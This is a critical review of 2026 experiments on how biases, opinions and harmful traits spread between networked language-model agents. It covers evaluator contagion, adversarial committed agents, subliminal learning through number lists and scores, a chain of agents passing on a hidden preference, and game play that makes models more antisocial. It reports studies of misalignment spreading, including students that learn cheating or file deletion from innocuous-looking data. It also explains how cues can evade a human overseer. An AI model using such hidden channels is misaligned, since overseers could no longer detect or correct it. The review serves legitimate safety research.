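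Liu ran the experiment four times with three copies of DeepSeek-chat instructed to prefer different things, and four times with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest eigenvalue averaged 1.391 for the copies and 1.296 for the mixed models. Setting the matrix's diagonal to 0 lowers these averages to 0.391 and 0.296, both well below the threshold for growth.

### Does mixing models amplify the spread?

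Liu concludes that it does, although the eigenvalue was lower for the mixed group. One argument for this compares identical models in a chain with mixed models in a full network, so the topology changes along with the models. For the chain, Liu multiplies the influences at each hop. In one run this gave 0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191, or 0.0055, which Liu interprets as suppression. But any product of numbers this small will be close to zero, and multiplying the matching influences from a typical run with mixed models gives an even smaller result, about 0.0034.

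The other argument relies on Liu's earlier paper, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026), which used an index of how strongly a model's weights concentrated on a few strategies. DeepSeek's index was 1.464 when GPT-4o evaluated it and 0.461 when it evaluated itself. The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of models, and GPT-4o may have stronger preferences than DeepSeek whichever model it evaluates. Even a random evaluator produced an index of 0.716, higher than self-evaluation did.

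A more basic problem for *Contagion Networks* is that γ measures distance without direction, so it also counts a change away from the evaluator's preference as influence. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the average γ was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for real models. A second comparison in the same paper gives 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for real models. With only six pairs of agents in each group, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.589 and p = 0.180).

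Liu argues that the whole matrix still separates the two, because coin flips gave a largest eigenvalue of about 1.19. But six influences averaging 0.169 would give about 1.34 if they were roughly equal. Liu also reports that identical models did not exceed 1 in any of 36 combinations of settings, but elsewhere gives their range as 1.067 to 2.344. Four repeats of each experiment can't resolve these contradictions, and they provide little evidence about other models, since each repeat used the same three.

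Liu tested a fully connected network directly in a single run with identical models. The diversity of each agent's strategies, measured as entropy, fell by between 0.014 and 0.026 from a maximum of 1.609. Liu calls this a cascade, but entropy fell more, by about 0.032, when a single evaluator judged one agent in a separate part of the study.

Other experiments suggest that mixing models has a much smaller effect. In Li and colleagues' layered networks, scores after four connected units were 2.04 times the starting level with GPT-4o mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times with both. The mixed group was in between, as it would be if each model contributed its own tendency. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) prompted one of four hiring agents to favour candidates according to ethnic or gender stereotypes. The bias spread to the rest of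 the panel whether the agents used the same model or each used a different one.

### Chains and dense networks

The three studies disagree about which topology carries more bias, partly because they define bias differently. Chataigner and colleagues measure movement towards a specific sexist answer. Li and colleagues count any unequal split between three people as bias, and Liu counts any change in the weights of reasoning strategies. Only a measure that includes the direction of change can show that a receiver took up what the sender wrote.

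Whether the bias starts in one agent or in all of them also matters. A single planted answer has its greatest effect in a chain, because agents in a dense network also read many ordinary answers, which dilute it. If every agent already leans slightly the same way, the other answers reinforce that lean, and reading more of them could make the group more extreme. This would reconcile the low divergence that Chataigner and colleagues found in dense networks with the stronger growth that Li and colleagues found when agents read the full history.

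In Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panel, all four agents read one another's assessments. Only one had the biased prompt, but the others took up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the prompt, two rounds into the five-round experiment. Two features of the design may explain why the bias spread here, when sexist answers mostly didn't spread in dense networks. The agents scored candidates from 1 to 5, so a small shift in judgment could change a score even if it wouldn't have changed a yes-or-no decision. The biased agent also wrote its own assessments, which were probably more plausible than a claim that women don't earn much money.

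## Experiments in which groups of models discuss an opinion

In the hiring panel, one biased agent changed the judgement of the other three. When every agent starts with its own opinion, the group could settle on the initial majority view or on the view the underlying model tends towards. Two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting evidence on which happens.

### Leaning against majority

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, discuss a topic for 80 rounds. Each group had one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, euthanasia or remote work, and the researchers randomly assigned each agent to start for, neutral or against. In every round, an agent read its own last reply and those of its neighbours in the network, then wrote a new one. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, later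 scored the replies, and the researchers put the scores on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

The groups usually reached agreement. The standard deviation of opinions within a group started at about 0.4 on Bitcoin, and the final value averaged 0.083 across 315 experiments on all topics. But DeGroot's averaging model correctly predicted what the groups would agree on (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Yazici and colleagues conclude that the consensus depends on the topic and the language model's leanings, and hardly at all on the starting opinions.

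That forecast is a weaker test than it looks, because the mean opinion in a group of 20 with random starting positions will usually lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, so averaging predicts a result near the middle almost every time. Its failure shows only that the groups left the middle. A further 150 experiments on Bitcoin and veganism are better evidence of whether groups will abandon a large starting majority, because they began with one. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay there, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism the model leaned in favour, and the pattern was reversed.

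De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, using groups of agents, usually 50, that voted instead of talking. One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". With Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 45 did, virtually every run ended with biological sex classification. De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", but the term only means that a group has settled on the side its members reject when they start evenly split, so it could apply even to their pair of pizza and pasta.

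Some groups did return to the side their model leans toward. Gemma's groups chose renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting point, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B always chose gender self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues used the curve fitted to each model's choices to calculate the share of opinion pairs for which a group could get stuck on the side its model leans against. This share was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They tested the calculation on 20 pairs per model, starting with about 95% of agents on the side the model leans against, and it correctly distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that returned.

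These shares depend partly on the prompt. Agents followed the majority under all five wordings that De Marzo and colleagues tried, which partly answers the PIMMUR audit's objection that instructions can produce a group's behaviour. But a different wording could change whether a particular pair gets stuck or recovers.

### How many committed agents it takes

De Marzo and colleagues warn in their summary that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a group irreversibly. In their main demonstration, they added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones that had settled on gender self-identification. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original view once the committed agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

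The 35 committed agents made up 41% of all the agents present, and the 225 made up 82%. Fewer than 35 were needed, because the same pair also flipped in a separate test that used at most 30 committed agents. Even 30 is still 38% of the combined group.

The paper also states that fewer than 10% can be enough in some cases. Its equation allows this, but mainly for groups whose agreement is barely stable. If agents have no leaning and a majority-following strength of 1.2, about 2 committed agents would tip a group of 50. At a strength of 2, it would take about 10. The weaker group is also much more likely to change sides by chance, so its new opinion would be less permanent. The paper's claim about "small numbers" therefore holds for some combinations of model and topic, but not for the one in its own demonstration.

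Committed agents may need fewer allies to sway a group if they can argue for their opinion. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), up to 10 of 50 Llama 3.2 agents held an extreme opinion throughout (2 on a scale from −2 to 2) and wrote a new justification for it in each of ten rounds. The other agents started with moderate views and read everyone's stance and reasons.

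| Topic | Ordinary agents' average shift, no committed agents | With 4 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.92 |

On AI regulation, almost the whole shift came from the committed agents. On the other three topics, the group was already moving in the same direction, and more than a third of the shift seen with ten committed agents also happened without any. The committed agents never argued against the model's leaning, so the experiment can't show whether ten of them could overcome it. Berjawi and colleagues also didn't remove the committed agents to see whether the change would last.

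They also report that the ordinary agents adopted the committed agents' vocabulary, even where opinions moved only moderately. But their measure compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it can't distinguish borrowed words from growing agreement.

### Why the two results differ

Yazici's and De Marzo's results conflict less than they first appear to. In both studies, groups that started evenly split moved towards the model's preferred side. The results differ only when most agents start on the other side, and Yazici and colleagues tested that on just two topics, Bitcoin and veganism. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that for about 40% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 70% with GPT-5 mini, a group can't stay on the side the model disfavours, even if most agents start there. Bitcoin and veganism may be among those pairs.

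The agents also read very different things. De Marzo's saw 49 labels, which showed only the size of the majority, while Yazici's typically read full replies from about three to seven neighbours. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much labels and reasons each influence a model. They had three copies of a model debate questions with fixed options, then edited what one of them read. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only a peer's final answer multiplied the odds of choosing that answer over its own earlier one by about 1.8, and seeing the peer's reasoning without the final line multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning often reveals the answer, so the second figure doesn't measure the effect of argument alone.

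If reasons are more persuasive than labels, Yazici's agents should have influenced each other more than De Marzo's did. But that influence would not necessarily preserve the starting majority. An agent that leans against Bitcoin may find the arguments against it more convincing, even when most of its neighbours are in favour. Its leaning can also affect the wording of its reasons, which the others then read, whereas a label has no wording to affect. Over 80 rounds of rewriting, the effect of a small leaning could build up, as it does in a chain.

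Memory seems a poor explanation for why Yazici's groups abandoned their starting opinions more readily than De Marzo's. De Marzo's agents never saw their own previous choice, whereas Yazici's read their last reply and were told to give it 60% or 80% of the weight, which should have helped them keep their starting opinions.

Scoring could exaggerate the leaning in Yazici's groups. A reply that cautiously supports Bitcoin but spends most of its length on the risks might receive a negative score. If the scorer makes this mistake consistently, every group will appear to drift in the same direction. De Marzo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting labels, but labels don't show whether an agent's support has weakened. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the model, topic and lopsided start the same and change only whether the agents exchange labels or arguments.

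### Measuring the leaning separately

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 30 agents that repeatedly rewrote their opinions after reading a few others. Two further agents campaigned for and against a claim, each with a limited number of messages. For every campaign, the researchers also ran the same network without a campaign, using the same personas and starting attitudes.

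Opinions drifted even then. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average fell by 0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and rose by 0.15 on the true claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths. On MMR, the drift accounted for about two fifths of the change seen when both campaigns were running.

With the drift subtracted, the two campaigns still moved the groups in opposite directions on three contested claims, one of which was that remote work lowers productivity. The effects didn't fade during eight further rounds without campaign messages. Discussion alone also made opinions more alike. Without any campaign, the variance within groups fell by 29% to 45% on every claim, and the size of the fall was unrelated to the drift.

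On well-supported claims, the results looked paradoxical. The campaign against the vaccination claim increased acceptance of it by 0.21. But Nasim and Fay checked the messages and found that 58% of those from the supposed opponent argued for the claim. On MMR, 97% of the messages from the agent assigned to blame the vaccine argued that it was not to blame. The campaign agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, which often declined to argue against the evidence. An experimenter who trusted the assigned roles would have wrongly concluded that the receivers were resisting persuasion, when most of the messages they read did not argue the assigned side.

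Probine and colleagues tested which equation best predicted how a discussion would go. They ran groups of 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, then fitted eight equations that combined neighbours' opinions, stubbornness, a preference for like-minded agents, and a leaning shared by all agents. The equations that included the shared leaning did best in nearly every case. Adding it cut the error in the predicted mean by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3, but didn't help for Gemma 3 on climate change. Adding stubbornness or the preference for like-minded agents improved the predictions very little. In several cases, the best predictions came from an equation in which agents ignored each other.

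The fitted weight for a model's own leaning was larger than the weight for its neighbours in all nine combinations of model and topic, but the size of the gap varied. On gun control, the fitted weights for Llama 3.1 were 0.289 for its leaning and 0.004 for its neighbours, while those for Gemma 3 were nearly equal, at 0.172 and 0.165. The statement that "models follow their leanings" would therefore be misleading about Gemma, though it fits Llama.

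The method may have inflated these leanings. An agent's starting score came from the instruction that assigned its stance, and later scores came from its posts. If the scoring software rates posts as more favourable than instructions, the first post will look like a shift towards a more favourable view even if the agent hasn't changed its mind. The agents were also reminded of their assigned stance before every post.

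Opinions that move outside their starting range are another possible sign of a leaning. Pokharel and Dantu had three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms, each reading one neighbour's answer over five rounds. They counted the runs in which an agent's confidence in the correct disease moved more than 10 percentage points outside the group's starting range. This happened in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3 32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. With a threshold of 2 points, the figure was about 75% for all three models, so they differ only when small movements are ignored.

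The next test was whether a leaning estimated from some runs could predict another run of the same case. For Llama, the leaning explained 44% of the variation in the agents' changes, compared with about 5% for equations without a separate leaning. For Qwen, it did slightly worse than those equations, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. Even the Llama result could come from shared arguments, because the agents explained their diagnoses to each other and no agent reconsidered its diagnosis alone.

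Together, these experiments suggest that the model's leaning often sets the direction in which opinions move, while the other agents affect how far and how fast they move. This fits Yazici and colleagues' finding that better-connected groups reached agreement sooner, and that the time groups took to halve their disagreement closely matched the averaging model's prediction. If each agent had simply been returning to the model's leaning on its own, extra connections would have made no difference.

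### Preferences that appear only in company

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports cases where asking a single copy of a model doesn't reveal the model's leaning. In the paper's naming game, two agents from a group of 24 each choose a letter without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds and doesn't know that a wider group exists.

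With ten letters to choose from, groups of each of the four models settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds per agent. They settled on some letters much more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B, which showed no significant preference among the letters on their first move.

A game with only two letters, Q and M, shows how such a preference can develop. Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of first moves, indistinguishable from chance. But it reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, so other agents met M more often and had more reason to choose it.

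The strength of this hidden preference also determined how easily committed agents could overturn a settled choice. Llama 3 70B agents using their weaker letter gave it up when committed agents made up 2% of the group, or about one in 48. Llama 2 70B agents using their stronger letter gave it up only when the share reached 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter with no committed agents at all. The Llama 3 groups were larger and had shorter memories than the others, so the 2% and 67% figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the tipping point varied too widely for a single percentage to apply to all groups of language models.

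Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked believed it was playing a single opponent. The textbook strategy against one opponent is to stick with the first letter that works, and since different pairs start with different letters, a group following it would never agree. The researchers also pointed out that knowledge of the game can't explain why a particular letter wins or why committed agents can overturn it.

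The answer is convincing on those last two points but less so on agreement itself. The agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time in their second round, and a simple rule learned in training could account for much of that. For the study of transfer, the reward for matching matters more than the rule's origin. Because the agents were told to coordinate, the game can't show how readily they would adopt another agent's opinion without a reason to.

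### What carries the influence inside the receiver

All of these experiments measure influence by what agents write or choose. Batra and colleagues also intervened inside the receiving model. They used three small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a peer's answer to its own earlier one.

A model computes a set of numbers for each token, layer by layer. An operation called attention lets it use the numbers for earlier tokens when computing those for later ones. The researchers left the peers' messages in the input but blocked later tokens from using them through attention. They compared the result with a run in which meaningless filler replaced the messages. If blocking had the same effect as the filler, they counted it as removing 100% of the peers' influence.

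| Model | Influence removed by blocking attention |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 132% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 117% |

Figures above 100% mean that blocking moved the receiver further from the peer's answer than the filler did. This could happen if blocking also disrupts other processing, or if the filler has its own effect. Blocking a passage of the same length from the receiver's own earlier reply didn't reduce the peers' influence in Qwen or Gemma, so the effect wasn't just general disruption. The remaining 20% in Qwen is probably because the block couldn't reach 24 of its 32 layers, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of through ordinary attention.

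A second method copies signals from one run to another instead of blocking them. Batra and colleagues gave a model two versions of a prompt that differed only in whether they described the peer's track record as strong or poor. At one layer, they copied the internal numbers for the description from the "strong" run into the "poor" run, then measured how much of the difference between the two answers this reproduced. About a third of the way through the layers, copying reproduced 24% of the difference in Qwen, 3% in Llama and 6% in Gemma.

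A low share doesn't mean the description was unimportant, because other tokens may already have picked up the information by that layer, and replacing it at its source would then come too late. The result suggests that the information stays in its original place for longer in Qwen. All the transplants were between two runs of the same model, so they don't show whether different models represent a peer's influence in the same way.

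The peer's description clearly affected the receiver's answer. For a receiver evenly divided between two options, changing the peer's record from poor to strong would raise the chance of choosing the peer's option to about 64% in Qwen, 71% in Llama and 87% in Gemma. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public had a smaller effect in all three models. Labelling the same text as the receiver's own previous answer also at least doubled the odds that the receiver would agree with it.

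Much of the influence took hold before the receiving agent had written anything. The researchers made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' output. Among Qwen agents that would go on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. The explanation that an agent writes after reading its peers may therefore come after the decision.

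This affects how much evidence a group's agreement provides. When the agents initially split two to one and later became unanimous, the majority's answer won 73% to 83% of the time. That could be conformity, but since all three agents were copies, the first two may have agreed because of a shared leaning that would eventually have moved the third as well. A comparison with agents working alone is more informative. After twelve rounds on questions that had divided them, three debating agents were right and wrong together so often that they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents reconsidering separately.

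### Groups of different models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups of copies of one model. Yazici, De Marzo, Probine, Pokharel, Berjawi, Flint Ashery, Batra and their colleagues each built their groups this way, and so did Nasim and Fay for the agents whose opinions they measured. Copies share a leaning, so it never cancels out, and each agent's text may already resemble what the others would have written. These experiments didn't test what happens when one model reads a different model's output, as when a civil servant passes a briefing from ChatGPT to Claude.

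De Marzo and colleagues compared the nine models across the study's opinion pairs and found that most leaned in similar directions, especially models from the same family. A mixed group might therefore drift the same way as a group of copies on many topics.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a rare test of mixed groups, with eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent had a memory of 20 slots, all filled at the start with its model's own meaningless five-letter label. In each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, dropping the oldest entry. The instructions didn't mention agreement or offer a reward.

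In all seven families, the group most often adopted the label of the strongest model. When only two models competed, the group adopted the larger one's label 67% of the time in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81% in Claude 5 and 83% in Qwen 3.5. Equal influence would give 50%. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, the models' shares were 39%, 36% and 25%, close to an even split.

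The larger models could say only a label, so they didn't win by arguing. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to how closely each model follows the majority in its own memory. A large model whose memory is mostly full of its own label keeps repeating that label, even as it receives other labels. A smaller model is less consistent and switches sooner. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found that larger models in a family tend to follow the majority more closely. This trait could make a large model influential when it starts with a settled view, but easy to sway when it joins a group that already agrees.

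The labels were chosen so that no model would have a reason to prefer one. On a question such as working from home, though, a small model with a strong leaning might hold out against a larger model with none, and a good argument might matter more than size or leaning.

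## Experiments on leanings that spread without being stated

In the group discussions, the opinions that swayed agents were visible in the transcripts. If a leaning can also spread through text that never expresses it, even a careful reader would not find it. The evidence for this is strong when one model trains on another's output, but much weaker when the model only reads that output.

### Subliminal learning

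In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026, first released in 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect. The researchers call this kind of transmission subliminal learning.

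Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of harmless questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training the model on them, its choice of animal didn't change, even when the prompt held the whole dataset. Training transferred preferences reliably only between models with a common origin, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A theorem partly explains this. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small step of training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output can't move the student's parameters against the direction in which the teacher's have changed. The theorem is about changes to parameters, so it gives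 no reason to expect preferences to transfer through reading.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe how the preference gets into the lists of numbers. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly alters everything the model writes, including the lists. A copy of the model trained on those lists learns a similar shift and so picks up the preference for cats. In a different model, the same preference corresponds to a different shift, so training on the lists does not pass it on.

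Later results differ on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. The effect also depended on context. A Qwen model that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% for a model without that training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, whereas *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new training tasks tested.

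Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) overturned two of the supposed limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect while training all of a small model's parameters, and they found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students trained on numbers came to favour the target animal more than any control did, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Most of these tests used models with 160 million parameters and no chat training, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

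When the teacher and student share a base model, the effect extends well beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which hold more information than the text. But another student, trained only on text, improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% by learning from answers unrelated to letters. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* describes a student agent whose rate of deleting files rose from 5% to 100%, although its training records came from safe-looking tasks and contained no deletion commands.

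Two experiments more closely resemble models editing or grading each other. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases as training text and found strong transfer for two of five animal preferences. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a judge's hidden preference can reach a student through scores alone. Transfer stopped when they removed only the difference between the judges' scores, a control that isolated the cause and that Liu's experiment with evaluators lacked. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from a judge built on another model.

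### A love of numbers

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pick up an unstated preference by reading. They arranged six copies of Qwen2.5-7B in a chain. In the first copy's system prompt, they told it to love a particular three-digit number, and in a user message they asked it to spread that love. The number is statistically linked to an animal in this model, so a copy told to love the number names the animal more often. The other five copies had an ordinary system prompt telling them to consider their colleagues' input and form their own opinions.

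After each conversation, the researchers showed every agent the messages it had sent or received and asked it 200 times to name its favourite animal. They ran 20 conversations per number and discarded the fewer than 1% in which an agent named the target animal.

With ten numbers linked to lions, the first agent mentioned lions 427 times as often, on average, as the model does without a system prompt or a conversation. By the sixth agent, the ratio had fallen to 3.1.

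Those ratios look impressive partly because Qwen normally hardly ever mentions lions. The most effective number multiplied the first agent's rate by 1,386, and no rate can exceed 100%, so the normal rate must be about 0.07% or less. At 3.1 times that rate, the sixth agent would mention lions in at most about one answer in 450.

The normal rate is also the wrong baseline, because a conversation about any favourite number changes the answers. Weckbecker and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ten random numbers as a control, like the neutral texts in studies of framing. Their figures imply that random numbers alone made the first agent mention lions about 21 times as often as normal. The first agent mentioned lions 20 times as often with the linked numbers as with random ones, and the sixth agent 2.1 times as often.

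Lions were also the most favourable case, since none of the other nine animals had a higher average ratio to random numbers at the sixth agent. The median ratio there was 1.3, and the linked numbers made no difference for penguins. The difference between linked and random numbers was statistically significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent, five at the fifth and three at the sixth. If the ten tests were independent, chance would produce three or more significant results only about 1% of the time, so some trace of the preference probably survives five hops, but only for some animals.

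The researchers also looked for an effect on truthfulness, using 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and a chain of three agents. They compared ten numbers that made the first agent more accurate with ten that made it less accurate. The average gap was 1.0 percentage point at the first agent, 0.6 at the second and 0.4 at the third, or about three of the 684 questions. The gaps were statistically significant, but the numbers were chosen for their opposite effects, so the gap between one that lowers accuracy and a random one could be smaller.

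Having the conversation at all lowered accuracy more. Accuracy was 78.7% with a neutral system prompt and no conversation, but after the conversation no agent averaged more than 74.2%, even with the numbers that favoured truth. The original subtitle of *Thought Virus* referred to "viral misalignment". The conference version refers to "subliminal biases" instead, which describes the results better.

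### Why the number survives

The agents pass on a preference for lions without stating it. Each agent openly tells the next that it loves a certain number, and reading that number separately leads each receiver to favor lions. Rewording the message doesn't remove the effect as long as the number stays in. This openness may explain why these agents changed their answers while Cloud and colleagues' model did not. That model's prompt contained long lists in which no number stood out, whereas the agents in the chain read praise for one number chosen for its effect.

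An overseer who didn't know about the link would therefore miss the preference for lions but would almost certainly notice the enthusiasm for a number. A filter that removed irrelevant numbers would probably stop this version of the effect, but it would be less useful in an accounting pipeline, where numbers are the content.

Weckbecker and colleagues caution that the links are specific to a model. They saw similar effects in groups of Llama 3.1 8B. In a group that mixes models, however, several might come to prefer a number while only one kind connects it to the animal. This limits the spread of the preference for the animal, but not necessarily the spread of the number. If the civil servant's second model repeated a phrase that had no effect on it, a third model of the same kind as the first could still be affected by it.

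Irrelevant details in a prompt can affect different models in similar ways. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that many weak cues, such as typos or the choice between two equivalent phrasings, can add up to a large change in a model's answer. When asked whether it was conscious, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "yes" in either none or all of 100 trials, depending on which ten animals the prompt listed. Across 16 other models, prompts designed to sway one model usually pushed another in the same direction, especially within the same model family. This transfer was clearest for lists of animals and less consistent for phrasing.

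Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose those cues to push in the same direction. In an ordinary briefing, weak cues would presumably point in different directions and largely cancel out, unless the sender's leaning influenced its choice of words throughout. The experiment didn't pass text from one model to another, so it shows that models are sensitive to weak cues but not that a leaning transfers between them.

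### Antisocial drift in games

A model might also become less cooperative after dealing with uncooperative ones, even if no one argues for selfishness. Chang, Luss and colleagues tested this at IBM in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), using DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-72B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran more than 3,500 games in which three copies of a model played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt. In each round, the players exchanged short messages and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

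In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore always scores more in a single round, although both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a high-stakes version, players were told that the winner would get a bonus and the player with the lowest score would be shut down.

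Before and after each game, the researchers gave players yes-or-no questions on 12 traits from a set Anthropic published. A trait score is the share of answers that express the trait. Six traits were prosocial, such as agreeableness. Four were antisocial: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that the ends justify the means, and a willingness to manipulate people. The other two concerned attitudes to risk.

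In uniform groups, all three players had the same default system prompt, which called them competitive game players. In mixed groups, one had that prompt, one was also told to value cooperation and honesty, and one was told to win by any means, including deception. Chang and colleagues measured changes only in a player with the default prompt. Averaging their results for the four antisocial traits gives these changes, in percentage points:

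| Model | Uniform group | Mixed group | Mixed, system prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt repeated and traits restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial, especially in mixed groups. The prosocial scores showed a similar split. Llama's agreeableness fell by 17 points in uniform groups and 32 in mixed ones, while four of gpt-oss's six prosocial scores rose in both kinds of group. The paper's general claim that models become more antisocial after play is therefore true of two of the four models.

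A system prompt may lose influence as a conversation grows, so one obvious remedy is to repeat it. Chang and colleagues did this before every turn, but it removed none of the significant antisocial changes. Qwen, which had become less antisocial without the repetition, became more antisocial with it. This is probably because the prompt described the player as competitive and included a reminder to follow the game's format, but didn't mention honesty or other people. Repeating a prompt with ethical instructions might have a different effect.

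The researchers tested their own remedy, which reminded the model of traits it had shown before the game. If a model had given the matching answer to at least 85% of the questions on a trait, they added a statement expressing that trait to the repeated prompt. An agreeable model, for example, might be told that it believes people deserve kindness and respect. By their criteria, this worked better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 combinations of model and trait. It didn't fully protect Llama, whose belief that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points.

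However, the reminders came from the same collection of statements as the test. A model that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably agree with similar statements, whether or not it would treat another player better. Researchers could check whether the reminders change behavior by putting the reminded players in a new game and counting how often they cooperate or deceive.

### Transfer or incentives

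The drift also occurred in the uniform groups, which had no malicious player. When every player had the same default prompt, DeepSeek's antisocial scores rose by 13.5 points, more than half the rise in mixed groups. Those players read each other's messages, so they could have influenced one another. But they had also been told to compete in games that often reward betrayal, and a model could become more cynical for that reason alone.

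The difference between mixed and uniform groups is better evidence of influence from other players. It was about 9 points for DeepSeek and nearly 25 for Llama, but less than 2 for the other two models. However, in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who keeps cooperating with a defector gets nothing, so distrusting a malicious opponent is a reasonable response to its moves. A model that has just been cheated might agree that the ends justify the means without having adopted anything its opponent wrote. The mixed groups also contained a benevolent player, which may have hidden part of the malicious player's effect.

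Each round separates talking from choosing, so researchers could vary the two independently. In one condition, software would replay the malicious player's exact moves but replace its messages with neutral remarks of the same length. If the default player drifted just as far, the moves and payoffs would be responsible. In a second, the opponent would write the malicious messages but make an ordinary player's moves, so any extra drift would come from the text. In a third, models would read the full transcript without playing or having anything to gain. If they became more antisocial than models that had read a transcript of an ordinary game, a personal stake in the result could not be the cause.

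## Experiments with messages that ask to be passed on

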